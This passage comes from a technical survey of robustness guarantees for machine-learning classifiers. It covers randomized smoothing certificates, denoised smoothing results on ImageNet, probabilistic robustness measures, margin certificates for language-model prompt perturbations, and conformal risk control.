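R is the largest radius that pA and pB alone can guarantee. For any perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier that has these exact probabilities at x but whose smoothed version changes its prediction. Lecuyer and colleagues had already proved a radius for Gaussian smoothing using tools from differential privacy, a theory of data protection, and another group had enlarged it, but both radii were smaller than the probabilities allowed. Cohen and colleagues' result also shows that Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 distance because the perturbations that the two probabilities guarantee won't change the prediction form exactly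 an ℓ2 ball. Researchers have since used other noise for other threat models, including discrete noise for text.

For a particular network, however, R may be far below the true radius. Cohen and colleagues prove that the two are equal if the base classifier is linear with two classes, but they also construct an example in which the gap is infinite. The input is a single number and σ is 1. The base classifier returns B on an interval centred on 0 and A everywhere else, and the interval is just wide enough to contain 49% of the noisy copies of 0. Noisy copies of any other input fall in the interval less often, so the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere and its true radius is infinite. But pA at 0 is only 0.51, so the certified radius there is 0.025.

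In the same example, the base classifier returns B at 0 while the smoothed classifier returns A. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier's answer. A company that certified the smoothed classifier but ran the base classifier to save time would have no guarantee.

### Certifying from samples

In practice pA is unknown, and Cohen and colleagues estimate it as follows.

1. Run 100 noisy copies of x through the base classifier and take the most frequent class as the candidate, A.
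2. Run n = 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many of them, k, the classifier assigns to A.
3. Compute from k and n a lower bound on pA that is too high with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If the lower bound is above one half, return A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs new samples because a class that won the first round partly by luck would otherwise look more probable than it is. A wrong candidate makes abstention likely but does not invalidate the certificate. Instead of estimating pB, the procedure sets it to 1 minus the lower bound on pA. Cohen and colleagues found that this reduces the certified radius only slightly, because most of the remaining probability usually belongs to a single runner-up.

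The lower bound in step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard method from 1934. It is the value of p at which the probability of k or more agreeing results out of n is exactly α. At any lower p, that many agreeing results would be even less likely. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the bound as the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, which ordinary statistical software can compute. If 90,000 of 100,000 samples agree, the lower bound is 0.897, and with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 0.63, compared with 0.64 if pA were exactly 0.9. If 900 of 1,000 agree, the bound falls to 0.867 and the radius to 0.56.

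When all n samples agree, the lower bound p on the top class's probability satisfies pⁿ = α. With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, p is 0.99993 and Φ⁻¹(p) is 3.81, so the radius at σ = 0.5 is about 1.9. No input can get a larger radius at these settings, even if the classifier returns the same class everywhere. The maximum radius grows slowly with the number of samples, from 1.23 with 1,000 to 1.60 with 10,000 and 2.17 with a million. To certify much larger radii, the defender has to add more noise.

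### Where chance enters

The guarantee covers even a perturbation designed with full knowledge of the network, because the argument does not rely on the perturbation being random. Only the noise samples are random, and the attacker cannot influence them as long as the noise is unpredictable.

Hu and colleagues object to any failure probability and to the extra samples needed to lower it. But a user can lower the failure probability, α, without taking more samples by accepting a slightly smaller radius. With 100,000 agreeing samples and σ = 0.5, reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the radius from 1.91 to 1.82. At one in a billion, the radius is still 1.77. The failure probability never reaches zero, but it can be far below the probability of many other failures in a computer system.

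False certificates also have little effect on published results. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction for them. If the procedure certifies 49% of 500 test images correctly at α = 0.001, the true certified accuracy on those images is at least 48.2% after correction, with 99% confidence.

A deployed system also has to estimate the smoothed classifier's prediction, because it cannot compute g exactly. Cohen and colleagues use a faster procedure that takes a majority vote and abstains if the vote is too close. It returns a class other than g(x) with probability at most α. With 100 samples it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and abstained on 12% of them, and with 10,000 samples it abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation just inside the certified radius, which can bring the two leading classes so close to a tie that the procedure usually abstains, even though g's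 prediction is unchanged. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the leading class keeps a clear majority.

### Results on ImageNet

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues correctly certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with 16% for the earlier method of Lecuyer and colleagues. The base classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images. This training is necessary because a network trained only on clean photographs performs poorly on noisy ones, and a low pA gives a small radius or none.

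Having to retrain the classifier is a drawback for a method that is meant to work with any network. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoids this by placing a second network, a denoiser, in front of a finished classifier. The system adds noise to the input, the denoiser reduces the noise, and the classifier labels the result. The theorem makes no assumption about the base classifier, so the denoiser and the classifier can together serve as one. A bad denoiser lowers pA and shrinks the radius, but it can't make a certificate false. The technique can protect image classifiers whose internals are hidden because a company offers them only through an online interface, but with these classifiers the custom-trained denoisers of 2020 did not match the results of Cohen and colleagues.

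Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images and learn to do so by recovering training images from noisy versions. At training step t, the noisy version is

√(a_t) · x + √(1 − a_t) · noise,

where a_t decreases as t increases and the noise has standard deviation 1. Dividing by √(a_t) gives the original image plus noise of variance (1 − a_t)/a_t. The defender picks the step at which this equals σ². For σ = 0.5, that is the step with a_t = 0.8. The system scales the noisy input by √(a_t) and passes it to the diffusion model.

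A diffusion model usually takes hundreds of steps to generate an image. Carlini and colleagues ran it only once per noisy copy and used its estimate of the clean image, which saved time and gave the classifier better images. They suggest that further steps can only destroy information about the original, since each step adds noise and the model then has to invent detail. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) likewise describes single-shot denoising as the alternative to an iterative process that takes more computation as the number of steps grows.

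Carlini and colleagues correctly certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 using a publicly available diffusion model and BEiT, a large vision transformer, without training either further. The best specially trained network had reached 57%. The advantage disappeared at large radii, and at radius 3 their system certified 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for a method based on specially trained networks.

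Zargarbashi and colleagues reported smoothing results in 2026 as a baseline for their substitute for sampling, which needs less computation. They used 2,000 noise samples per image for a ResNet-50 and 10,000 for a vision transformer with a diffusion denoiser. The table lists their figures with the earlier ones and those of LipNeXt with two billion parameters. All figures are percentages of ImageNet test images, and the last five columns give certified accuracy at the stated ℓ2 radius.

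| Classifier | Clean accuracy | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ResNet-50, 2019, σ = 0.25 | 67 | – | – | 49 | – | – |
| Smoothed ResNet-50, 2019, σ = 0.5 | 57 | – | – | 46 | – | 37 |
| Denoiser and BEiT, 2022, σ = 0.25 | 82.8 | – | – | 71.1 | – | – |
| Denoiser and BEiT, 2022, σ = 0.5 | 77.1 | – | – | – | – | 54.3 |
| Smoothed ResNet-50, 2026, σ = 0.5 | 60.0 | 56.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 | 41.1 | – |
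| Denoiser and vision transformer, 2026, σ = 0.5 | 59.4 | – | 55.2 | 51.6 | 48.2 | – |
| LipNeXt, trained for 0.14 | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – | – |
| LipNeXt, trained for 1 | 41.0 | – | – | – | – | 22.4 |

At radius 36/255, or 0.14, the smoothed ResNet-50 has a certified accuracy of 56.1%, compared with 41.2% for LipNeXt. The comparison favours LipNeXt in one respect, because it was trained for this radius, while σ = 0.5 is more noise than such a small radius requires. Zargarbashi and colleagues give no figure for the vision transformer at 0.14, but it must be at least the 55.2% they report at 0.25, since an input certified at one radius is also certified at every smaller one. At radius 1, the smoothed ResNet-50 of 2019 has a certified accuracy of 37%, compared with 22.4% for the LipNeXt of 2026.

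The transformer's figures for 2026 are surprisingly low. It classified 59.4% of images correctly, while Carlini and colleagues' 2022 system, which has the same design, classified 77.1% correctly at the same noise level. The 2026 row is therefore a poor guide to the best that denoised smoothing can do. The 2022 system did have an advantage over LipNeXt, because its off-the-shelf models were trained on extra data.

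On CIFAR-10 the two approaches are closer. A fine-tuned version of Carlini and colleagues' smoothing system reached a clean accuracy of 91.2% and a certified accuracy of 79.3% at radius 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5. The largest LipNeXt reached a clean accuracy of 92.7% and a certified accuracy of 81.7% at radius 0.14, but only 55.8% at 0.42. Certified accuracy is similar near the smallest radius, and smoothing's is higher at larger radii.

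### The cost of sampling

LipNeXt certifies an image with a single run of the network. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image by randomised smoothing with 100,000 samples took 110 seconds on a single graphics card. Hu and colleagues note that because smoothing takes so much computation, most tests of it have used at most 1,000 images.

Some inputs need fewer samples than others. Extra samples still enlarge the radius when pA is near 1, but when pA is near one half the radius is tiny however many samples the system draws. Chen and colleagues' procedure therefore draws a small number of samples to find a rough range for pA, then picks the smallest total that keeps the loss of radius within a set limit. With a limit of 0.05, it reduced the time for an ImageNet test at σ = 1 from 962 minutes to 250. The average certified radius was 0.958, against 0.917 for a fixed sample size that took the same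 time. However, the procedure reuses its first samples in the final bound, so its confidence level lacks the simple justification that two separate batches provide.

### The accuracy cost of noise

A larger σ raises the maximum radius that can be certified but makes every image harder to recognise. For the ResNet-50 of Cohen and colleagues, clean accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1. Only the model with σ = 1 had any certified accuracy at radius 2, where it reached 19%. It did worse at small radii, with 38% at radius 0.5 compared with 49% for σ = 0.25. A defender has to choose σ in advance and therefore decide whether small or large perturbations matter more.

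Denoising is the most successful response so far. At the same three noise levels, Carlini and colleagues' system had clean accuracies of 82.8%, 77.1% and 60.0%. Its classifier reached 88.6% without noise, so accuracy fell by about 6 points at the lowest noise level and almost 29 at the highest. Better denoisers can reduce this loss only if the noise leaves enough of the image to identify the class.

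Other researchers have tried to adapt the defence to each input at test time. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, describe most of these schemes as heuristic and report that tailored attacks soon defeated them. This is consistent with the theorem, which holds for a noise level σ that does not change with the input. If an attacker can influence σ by changing the input, the proof no longer applies as it stands.

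### High-dimensional inputs

The ℓ∞ distance causes more serious trouble. An attacker who may change each of d input values by up to s can move the input by an ℓ2 distance of s · √d. For a 224 × 224 colour image, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388. The largest radius available at σ = 0.5, about 1.9, therefore covers an ℓ∞ change of only 0.005, or about one brightness step out of 255. The usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 samples agreed, σ would have to be 3.2, more than three times the full brightness range, and no classifier could recognise much in an image with that much noise.

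Changing the noise distribution does not solve the problem. In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) review proofs that, for broad classes of noise distributions, the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks with input dimension d at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). For p = 2 the exponent is zero, so the radius need not shrink, but for ℓ∞ it shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d.

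Cohen and colleagues reply that a classifier can tolerate more noise in larger images. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels reduces a 224 × 224 image to 56 × 56 and cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter, so a classifier can tolerate a σ four times as large at the higher resolution. The square root of d is also four times as large, so the ℓ∞ radius is unchanged. Smoothing therefore need not get worse with every added pixel. But the argument holds only if the added pixels carry no detail the classifier needs, and it does not show that the ℓ∞ radius is large at any resolution. On full-size ImageNet images, accuracy had dropped to 60% or below at σ = 1, far short of 3.2.

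### Collecting more information about the classifier

Ettedgui and colleagues dispute that these limits are inherent to smoothing. They argue that the usual certificate uses too little information. It is computed from a single probability and must hold for every classifier that could have produced that probability, most of which are very different from the network being certified. They compare the usual certificate with a perfect one, which is the lowest probability that the predicted class actually has anywhere in the ball. The difference between the two is robustness that the smoothed classifier has but the usual method can't prove.

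When the noise is drawn uniformly from a ball and the decision boundary is a cone, this difference grows as the cone becomes more sharply curved. For the most extreme cone, it approaches 1, its largest possible value, as the number of dimensions increases. The usual certificate then guarantees nothing, even though no permitted attack would succeed.

A simple test checks whether real networks are affected. If the usual certificate is exact for an image, the probability of the predicted class must fall as the noise ball grows. On CIFAR-10, that probability rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. A better certificate exists for those images, but the test does not measure how much better it is.

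One proposal keeps the smoothing noise as it is and probes the base classifier with several other noise distributions during certification. Each distribution gives another probability that the worst-case classifier must match, and a generalised Neyman–Pearson lemma finds the worst case among the classifiers that match them all. The resulting bound is never lower than the usual one. Clean accuracy does not change, because the extra noise is not used in prediction. With enough distributions, the bound comes as close as desired to the perfect certificate.

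Ettedgui and colleagues proved that this is possible, but they did not turn the proof into a working certificate for real networks. The number of distributions in their proof grows exponentially with the number of input values, so the method cannot be applied directly to photographs. Finding the worst case is also a hard optimisation problem, and every step requires more sampling. Far fewer distributions are needed if the analyst already knows something about the decision boundary. For example, two are enough for a cone with a known tip. But this knowledge depends on the particular network, and smoothing was attractive mainly because it did not require such knowledge.

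## The case for measuring robustness over a distribution of perturbations

Lipschitz networks and smoothed classifiers both guard against the worst perturbation in a set, and both lose accuracy by doing so. Robey and colleagues argue that a few rare perturbations cause most of this loss. Adversarial examples seem to occupy very little volume, so a classifier that must be right everywhere in the set has to allow for points that random variation would almost never reach. In their CIFAR-10 tests, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 94.4% to 84.4%.

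Supporters of a probabilistic measure add that deployed systems mostly face random variation and rarely face an optimal attack. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, mention sensor noise and unsophisticated attackers who try random changes. Neither they nor Robey and colleagues measure how common such variation is compared with deliberate attacks, so this part of the case is only plausible. There is better evidence that random variation does damage. Zhou and colleagues found that changes to the prompt's layout cut the language model Llama-3.1-8B's balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) by 55 percentage points on one question-answering task.

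### Probabilistic robustness

Let r be a probability distribution over perturbations δ, and let y be the true class of x. The probabilistic robustness of the classifier f at x is

PR(x) = P(f(x + δ) = y), with δ drawn from r.

For a tolerance ρ, Robey and colleagues report ProbAcc(ρ), the share of test inputs for which PR(x) is at least 1 − ρ. Other researchers report the average of PR(x) over the test set.

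The two summaries can lead to different conclusions about a classifier. An average of 99% could mean that every input fails under 1% of perturbations, or that 1% of inputs fail under all of them. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, prefer the average, which they call tower robustness, because a tolerance needs its own justification and results with different tolerances are hard to compare. They also show that each measure bounds the other. For example, if ProbAcc(0.01) is 90%, the average is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1%, and at most 99.9%.

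### Bounding the failure rate by sampling

Nobody can compute PR(x) exactly for a large network, but anyone who can draw from r can bound it. The tester draws n perturbations, runs the network on each and counts the wrong predictions, k. Mu and Lim recommend an exact binomial test, which computes the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure rate were ρ:

p-value = Σ (from i = 0 to k) of (n choose i) · ρⁱ · (1 − ρ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ.

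The tester calculates the probability of seeing so few failures if the true failure rate were ρ. If this probability is below a set level, such as 5%, the tester concludes that the failure rate is below ρ. With no failures in n samples, the probability is (1 − ρ)ⁿ. At the 5% level, establishing a failure rate below 1% then takes 299 samples, and a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. For very rare failures, Wang and colleagues point to an older method that splits the rare event into a chain of more common ones and estimates each separately.

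Robey and colleagues used 100 samples per image and treated the observed share of failures as the true failure rate. An image with a true failure rate of 2% has about a 40% chance of showing at most one failure in 100 samples, and so of passing at a tolerance of 1%. Such errors partly cancel over a whole test set, but a guarantee for one input can't rely on that.

The calculation is the same as for the smoothing certificate, but it applies to the original network, whose predictions and speed stay the same. However, the result applies only to perturbations drawn from the distribution r, not to every perturbation within a radius.

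### What a small tolerance buys

Robey and colleagues prove that in one simple setting, allowing a few failures almost eliminates the loss of accuracy from requiring robustness. Their setting has two classes of Gaussian-distributed inputs and perturbations drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius ε. The best linear classifier for worst-case robustness has to keep inputs a distance ε from the boundary. For probabilistic robustness, this distance shrinks to v_ρ, the distance from the ball's center at which a flat cut leaves a fraction ρ of the volume on the far side.

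In high dimensions v_ρ is tiny, because a random perturbation, like smoothing noise, moves the input very little along any one direction. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and a tolerance of 1%, v_ρ is about 0.04ε. Suppose both classes are equally common and their means lie two standard deviations from the boundary, so clean accuracy is 97.7%. If ε is one standard deviation, worst-case accuracy is 84.1%, while ProbAcc(0.01) is 97.5%. For any fixed tolerance above zero, the gap between ProbAcc and the best clean accuracy shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of dimensions d grows, but at zero tolerance it does not shrink.

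This is possible with a flat boundary, but ordinary training of deep networks does not achieve it. A standard CIFAR-10 network in the same paper classified 94.4% of clean images correctly, but its ProbAcc(0.01) was 79.2% under uniform noise of up to 8/255 per value.

A similar argument applies to sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to learn a good classifier. Two classifiers that differ on only a tiny part of the perturbation set can have completely different worst-case losses, whereas the probabilistic loss ignores differences smaller than the tolerance. For any ρ₀ between 0 and 1/2, Robey and colleagues construct a family of classifiers for which worst-case learning needs a number of examples proportional to log₂(1/ρ₀), while probabilistic learning needs only a constant number for every tolerance from ρ₀ to 1 − ρ₀. The family depends on ρ₀, and the theorem shows only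 that such families exist, not that image networks belong to one.

Training for a tolerance ρ would ideally minimise the loss that only a share ρ of perturbations exceeds. Because that loss is hard to optimise, Robey and colleagues minimise an upper bound on it, the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst share ρ of perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network reached a ProbAcc(0.01) of 88.6%, compared with 82.9% for the best adversarially trained network. Its accuracy was 93.8% on clean images and 0.7% under a gradient attack.

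### From a reference distribution to the real one

All these figures depend on r, which may differ from the distribution that occurs in use. The inequality that Zhou and colleagues use to connect the two has a short proof. Let q be the density of the reference distribution Q and p the density of the real distribution P, and suppose that p is never more than K times q. For any set A of perturbations that cause a failure,

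P(A) = ∫ p over A ≤ K · ∫ q over A = K · Q(A).

The argument doesn't require knowing where the failures are or what shape p has, but it does require more samples. To guarantee a real failure rate below 1% with K = 10, the tester has to show a failure rate below 0.1% under the reference distribution. This takes about 3,000 samples without a failure, compared with 299 if P were known.

The bound is weak in high dimensions because K can become very large. If input values are perturbed independently, each with a density that peaks at 1.1 times the uniform density, K is 1.1 for one value but 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, for a hundred. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by applying the bound to a single number, which is how far a perturbation shifts the input's features along the line towards a rival class. One number is enough because only this shift matters when the last layer is linear.

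### A margin condition under uniform perturbations

The margin certificate of Zhou and colleagues combines the density ratio with a bound on how far random perturbations shift the margin. In their notation, ρ(x, y) is the margin, not the tolerance, and φ is the failure rate they are willing to accept. The vector x holds the features that enter the last layer, and the margin is the distance from x to the nearest boundary with a rival class:

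ρ(x, y) = min over i ≠ y of (⟨w_y − w_i, x⟩ + b_y − b_i) / ‖w_y − w_i‖,

where w_i and b_i are the weights and the constant for class i. A perturbation δx changes the margin by f(x, y, δx) = ρ(x + δx, y) − ρ(x, y), and the prediction stays correct as long as the new margin is positive.

The certificate assumes that the real distribution D of perturbations has density at most C inside a box 𝓑 of volume V_𝓑, and that a perturbation falls outside the box with probability at most ε_𝓑. The uniform density on the box is 1/V_𝓑, so the ratio K above equals C · V_𝓑. The certificate also assumes that the shift in margin lies between −c and c, where c is the largest shift in either direction that a perturbation in the box can cause.

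Let μ_u and ν_u be the mean and variance of the shift under uniform perturbations. The proof runs as follows.

1. By the density-ratio bound, the real failure rate is at most C · V_𝓑 times the uniform failure rate, plus ε_𝓑.
2. This total is at most φ if the uniform failure rate is at most e^(−κ), where κ = ln(C · V_𝓑 / (φ − ε_𝓑)).
3. A failure means that the shift is −ρ(x, y) or lower, which puts it at least t = ρ(x, y) + μ_u below its mean.
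4. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often a bounded random quantity strays far from its mean, gives this event a probability of at most exp(−t² / 2c²). That is no more than e^(−κ) if t is at least c√(2κ).

The prediction therefore survives with probability at least 1 − φ if

ρ(x, y) > −μ_u + min(ξ_H, ξ_B).

The Hoeffding term is ξ_H = c√(2κ). The Bernstein term, which also uses the variance, is ξ_B = γ + √(γ² + 2κν_u), with γ = (2/3)cκ.

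For example, let c = 1, μ_u = −0.2, ν_u = 0.05, C · V_𝓑 = 2, ε_𝓑 = 0.01 and φ = 0.1. Then κ is 3.10, ξ_H is 2.49 and ξ_B is 4.21, so the certificate requires a margin above 2.69. But no perturbation in the box can reduce the margin by more than 1, so an input with a margin of 1.1 is safe from all of them even though it fails the certificate's requirement.

When φ is 0.1, the probabilistic condition is always stricter than a worst-case check over the same box. C · V_𝓑 has to be at least the probability that D gives to the box, so κ is at least ln(1/φ), which is 2.30. That makes ξ_H at least 2.15c and ξ_B at least 3.07c, while μ_u can't exceed c. The required margin is therefore above 1.15c, and any margin above c rules out failures in the box. For any input that meets the condition, the density ratio no longer matters, and the only remaining risk is a perturbation outside the box.

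The looseness comes from the inequalities, not from using a reference distribution. If D is uniform and the shift is uniform between −c and c, a direct calculation gives a failure rate of 10% at a margin of 0.8c. Counting failures among sampled perturbations and multiplying the resulting bound by K would also avoid the looseness.

### Certification rates

Zhou and colleagues tested the certificate on three open language models with seven or eight billion parameters each. They chose classification tasks where the model answers with its first output token, and where it did well on clean prompts but lost accuracy under perturbation. For each task they took 200 prompts and perturbed each one in 200 ways. Format perturbations change the template, for example from "Sentence 1:" to "Sentence [I]-". Text perturbations add typing errors, invisible characters or markup.

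Zhou and colleagues also tried to raise the certification rate by correcting a systematic error. Random perturbations scatter the model's scores and often also shift them in a consistent direction from their clean values. This shift lowers the margin on average and makes μ_u negative. To subtract the expected shift, they use a linear correction fitted on clean and perturbed versions of the training prompts. They call this debiasing, and it requires no class labels.

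The table shows the average percentage of prompts certified at φ = 0.1, before and after debiasing. Besides Hoeffding's inequality, Zhou and colleagues used Chebyshev's, which uses only the variance. They report no rates for the Bernstein form.

| Model and perturbation | Hoeffding, before | Hoeffding, after | Chebyshev, before | Chebyshev, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, format | 0 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 17.4 |
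| Olmo, format | 3.9 | 17.0 | 8.9 | 36.4 |
| Qwen, format | 0 | 27.4 | 9.4 | 55.7 |
| Llama, text | 4.8 | 6.2 | 20.7 | 29.5 |
| Olmo, text | 2.7 | 1.6 | 8.8 | 13.5 |
| Qwen, text | 12.4 | 31.0 | 32.4 | 63.8 |

Results on individual tasks vary widely around these averages. Debiasing raised Qwen's rate for format perturbations, as calculated with Chebyshev's inequality, from 0 to 94.3% on a task of choosing story titles, but the rate stayed at 0 on the question-answering task where Llama lost 55 points. Debiasing also reduced average balanced accuracy on clean prompts by 1% to 16% of its former value, depending on the model and the kind of perturbation.

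The guarantee allows 10% of a certified prompt's perturbed versions to fail, but balanced accuracy on those versions was close to 100% on most tasks and never below 91.9%. A condition that in theory excludes every failure in the box should produce about this result. The high accuracy also suggests that many prompts that would meet the 90% target go uncertified.

Zhou and colleagues estimated the ends of each box from half of a prompt's perturbations. That sample can miss larger shifts, so ε_𝓑 is still an assumption. The certificate for a single prompt also has to be computed from the clean version, and in tasks with several classes it usually requires the correct answer too. A deployed system receives the prompt with the typing errors already in it, so it can't compute this certificate, although it could compute a worst-case one from the altered prompt.

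### Adversarial training as a rival

Training directly for probabilistic robustness may not be the best way to achieve it. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods on 229 models, covering seven image datasets and ten architectures. The methods included standard training, training on images with random noise, CVaR training, six kinds of adversarial training, and a hybrid that trains on the adversarial example with the largest surrounding region of failures. For each model, the study measured clean accuracy, accuracy under four attacks, the average of PR(x), ProbAcc(ρ), training time, and the drop in robustness from training images to test images.

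*PRBench* concludes that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free" and suggests there may be little practical need for separate methods. This conclusion depends on which images the measure includes. *PRBench* computes its probabilistic measures only over images that the model classifies correctly without noise, while Robey and colleagues count all images. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in percent except for the last column. PGD is a standard attack that takes repeated gradient steps, and KL-PGD is a variant that looks for the largest change in the predicted probabilities. The column for all images is the product of clean accuracy and ProbAcc(0.01) on correctly classified images, so it leaves out any image that the model classifies correctly only with noise.

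| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under Carlini–Wagner attack | ProbAcc(0.01), correctly classified images | ProbAcc(0.01), all images | Average PR at radius 0.12 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9 | 0.0 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 47.1 | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2 | 0.0 | 94.9 | 89.4 | 70.5 | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.9 | 0.0 | 92.6 | 83.2 | 68.3 | 61 |
| Adversarial, PGD | 83.8 | 49.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 94.9 | 30 |
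| Adversarial, KL-PGD | 87.6 | 47.1 | 98.1 | 85.9 | 94.7 | 27 |
| Hybrid | 86.4 | 47.4 | 98.2 | 84.8 | 95.5 | 160 |

ProbAcc(0.01) is measured with uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value, about 8/255. Adversarial training scores highest on correctly classified images, but on all images the simplest method, training on uniform noise, scores highest at 89.4%, and even standard training beats adversarial training with PGD. Counting only correctly classified images also reverses the result of Robey and colleagues. Their CVaR network beats PGD training by 88.6% to 82.3% on all images but loses by 94.4% to 97.6% on correctly classified ones.

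A user who wants to know how often the system will be right under noise needs the figure for all images. *PRBench* leaves out misclassified images because a stable wrong answer is not a meaningful kind of robustness. Wrong answers should not be rewarded, but counting all images does not reward them, since an image passes only if the prediction is right. Leaving misclassified images out also hides the accuracy that adversarial training gives up.

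The case for adversarial training is stronger when the noise is larger than expected. At four times the training radius, PGD training still has an average PR of 94.9% on correctly classified images, compared with 70.5% for training on uniform noise. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives 79.5% and 66.4%, so PGD training still leads when misclassified images count as failures. It also keeps its lead under Gaussian or Laplace noise, even against networks trained on that same noise. However, its PR drops more from training to test images, by 11.4 points compared with 4.8 for training on uniform noise.

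### Who chooses the distribution?

Most of this work uses uniform or Gaussian noise because it is convenient. Two papers from 2026 try to give better reasons for the choice of distribution.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, derive the distribution of perturbations from the attack. An attacker looks for an input x′ that minimises c₁‖x′ − x‖² − c₂ · loss(x′), staying near x while raising the network's error. Randomising this search leads to a distribution whose density is the product of a factor from the loss term, which is large where the network errs, and a Gaussian centred on x from the distance term. They use the Gaussian as the distribution of perturbations and prove a lower bound on robustness under it.

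They write the bound in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, but most of the terms cancel. What remains is

P(failure) ≤ (average loss under the Gaussian) / (smallest loss of any misclassified input).

With the usual cross-entropy loss, a misclassified input has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, because the classifier gives its true class a probability of at most one half. Dividing the average loss by this minimum gives an upper bound on the failure rate, so an average loss of 0.05 guarantees a failure rate below about 7.2%. In principle, the method should therefore minimise the average loss on noisy images, but in practice it trains on adversarial examples and gives slightly less weight to those with extreme losses.

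On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, average PR at the largest noise level was 80.6%, compared with 77.0% for PGD training, but accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 45.8% to 32.5%. At the smallest noise level tested, PR improved by only 0.3 points. The derivation gives only a weak answer to the question of who chooses the distribution, because the Gaussian follows from measuring distance by the squared ℓ2 norm, and that choice provides no information about the noise a camera or a user will produce.

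Wang and colleagues instead define non-parametric probabilistic robustness as the lowest value of PR(x) over a set of admissible distributions, so they don't have to commit to one. It can't be higher than PR(x) under any single distribution in the set, or lower than worst-case robustness. To estimate it, they train a small network to produce a mixture of Gaussians that causes as many failures as possible within the permitted radius, then measure PR(x) on samples from that mixture. The table shows their results for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, as percentages of correctly classified images that remain correct.

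| Perturbations | ℓ∞ radius 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.7 | 99.3 | 97.3 |
| Learned, same for all images | 97.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 |
| Learned, depends on the class | 95.6 | 86.5 | 64.9 |
| Learned, depends on the image | 98.7 | 95.0 | 84.2 |
| PGD attack | 34.9 | 6.3 | 0.1 |

A tester who assumed uniform noise at radius 16/255 would report a failure rate under 3%, but another random distribution within the same limits causes failures 35% of the time. This is the clearest evidence that the failure rate under one convenient distribution does little to predict the rate under others.

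Wang and colleagues describe their estimate as conservative, but it is not a guaranteed lower bound, because any distribution their search finds can only put an upper limit on the true minimum. Distributions that may depend on the image include those that ignore it, so allowing that dependence can't raise the true minimum. Yet the estimate was 84.2% for perturbations that depend on the image and 73.3% for those that are the same for all images, so the search evidently missed the worst image-dependent distribution.

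The evaluator must still choose which distributions to admit. If the set includes distributions that always produce the same perturbation, the minimum robustness over the set equals worst-case robustness, and the probabilistic approach has no advantage. The density-ratio bound is a compromise that is exact for one natural set, all distributions whose density is at most K times that of the reference. The worst of these puts K times the reference density on the perturbations that cause failures, so its failure rate is K · Q(A), up to a maximum of 1, where Q(A) is the reference failure rate. If Q(A) is 0.001, the worst failure rate is 1% at K = 10 and 10% at K = 100. At K = 1,000 it reaches 100%, which matches an optimal attack.

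## The case for guarantees over a distribution of future inputs

Probabilistic robustness gives up protection against the worst perturbation. Other researchers keep that protection but let the system wrongly approve a small share of future inputs. They do this to reduce computation. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images by randomised smoothing takes more than 1,500 hours on one graphics card. The estimate uses Cohen and colleagues' time per image from 2019, and newer cards are faster.

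Zargarbashi and colleagues consider much of this effort wasted, because most inputs that reach a system are clean. An operator can often collect a few hundred typical inputs with little effort. If the operator can tolerate a limited rate of wrong approvals, those inputs are enough to calibrate a test that needs much less computation. They suggest using this test for tasks such as auditing large datasets, filtering content in bulk, and deciding which inputs to send on to the more computationally demanding certificate.

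### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a method for choosing a threshold so that the average error on future inputs stays below a set level α. Suppose a system approves an input when its score exceeds a threshold λ. Let L(x, λ) be 1 if the system approves x and should not have, and 0 otherwise. Raising λ can only turn approvals into refusals, so L never increases as λ rises. The operator collects n calibration inputs and picks the lowest λ for which

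(1 + Σ L(xᵢ, λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 stands for the future input, which the formula counts as a mistake because nobody has seen it yet. With 99 calibration inputs and α = 0.05, the operator can allow four mistakes, since (1 + 4)/100 is 0.05.

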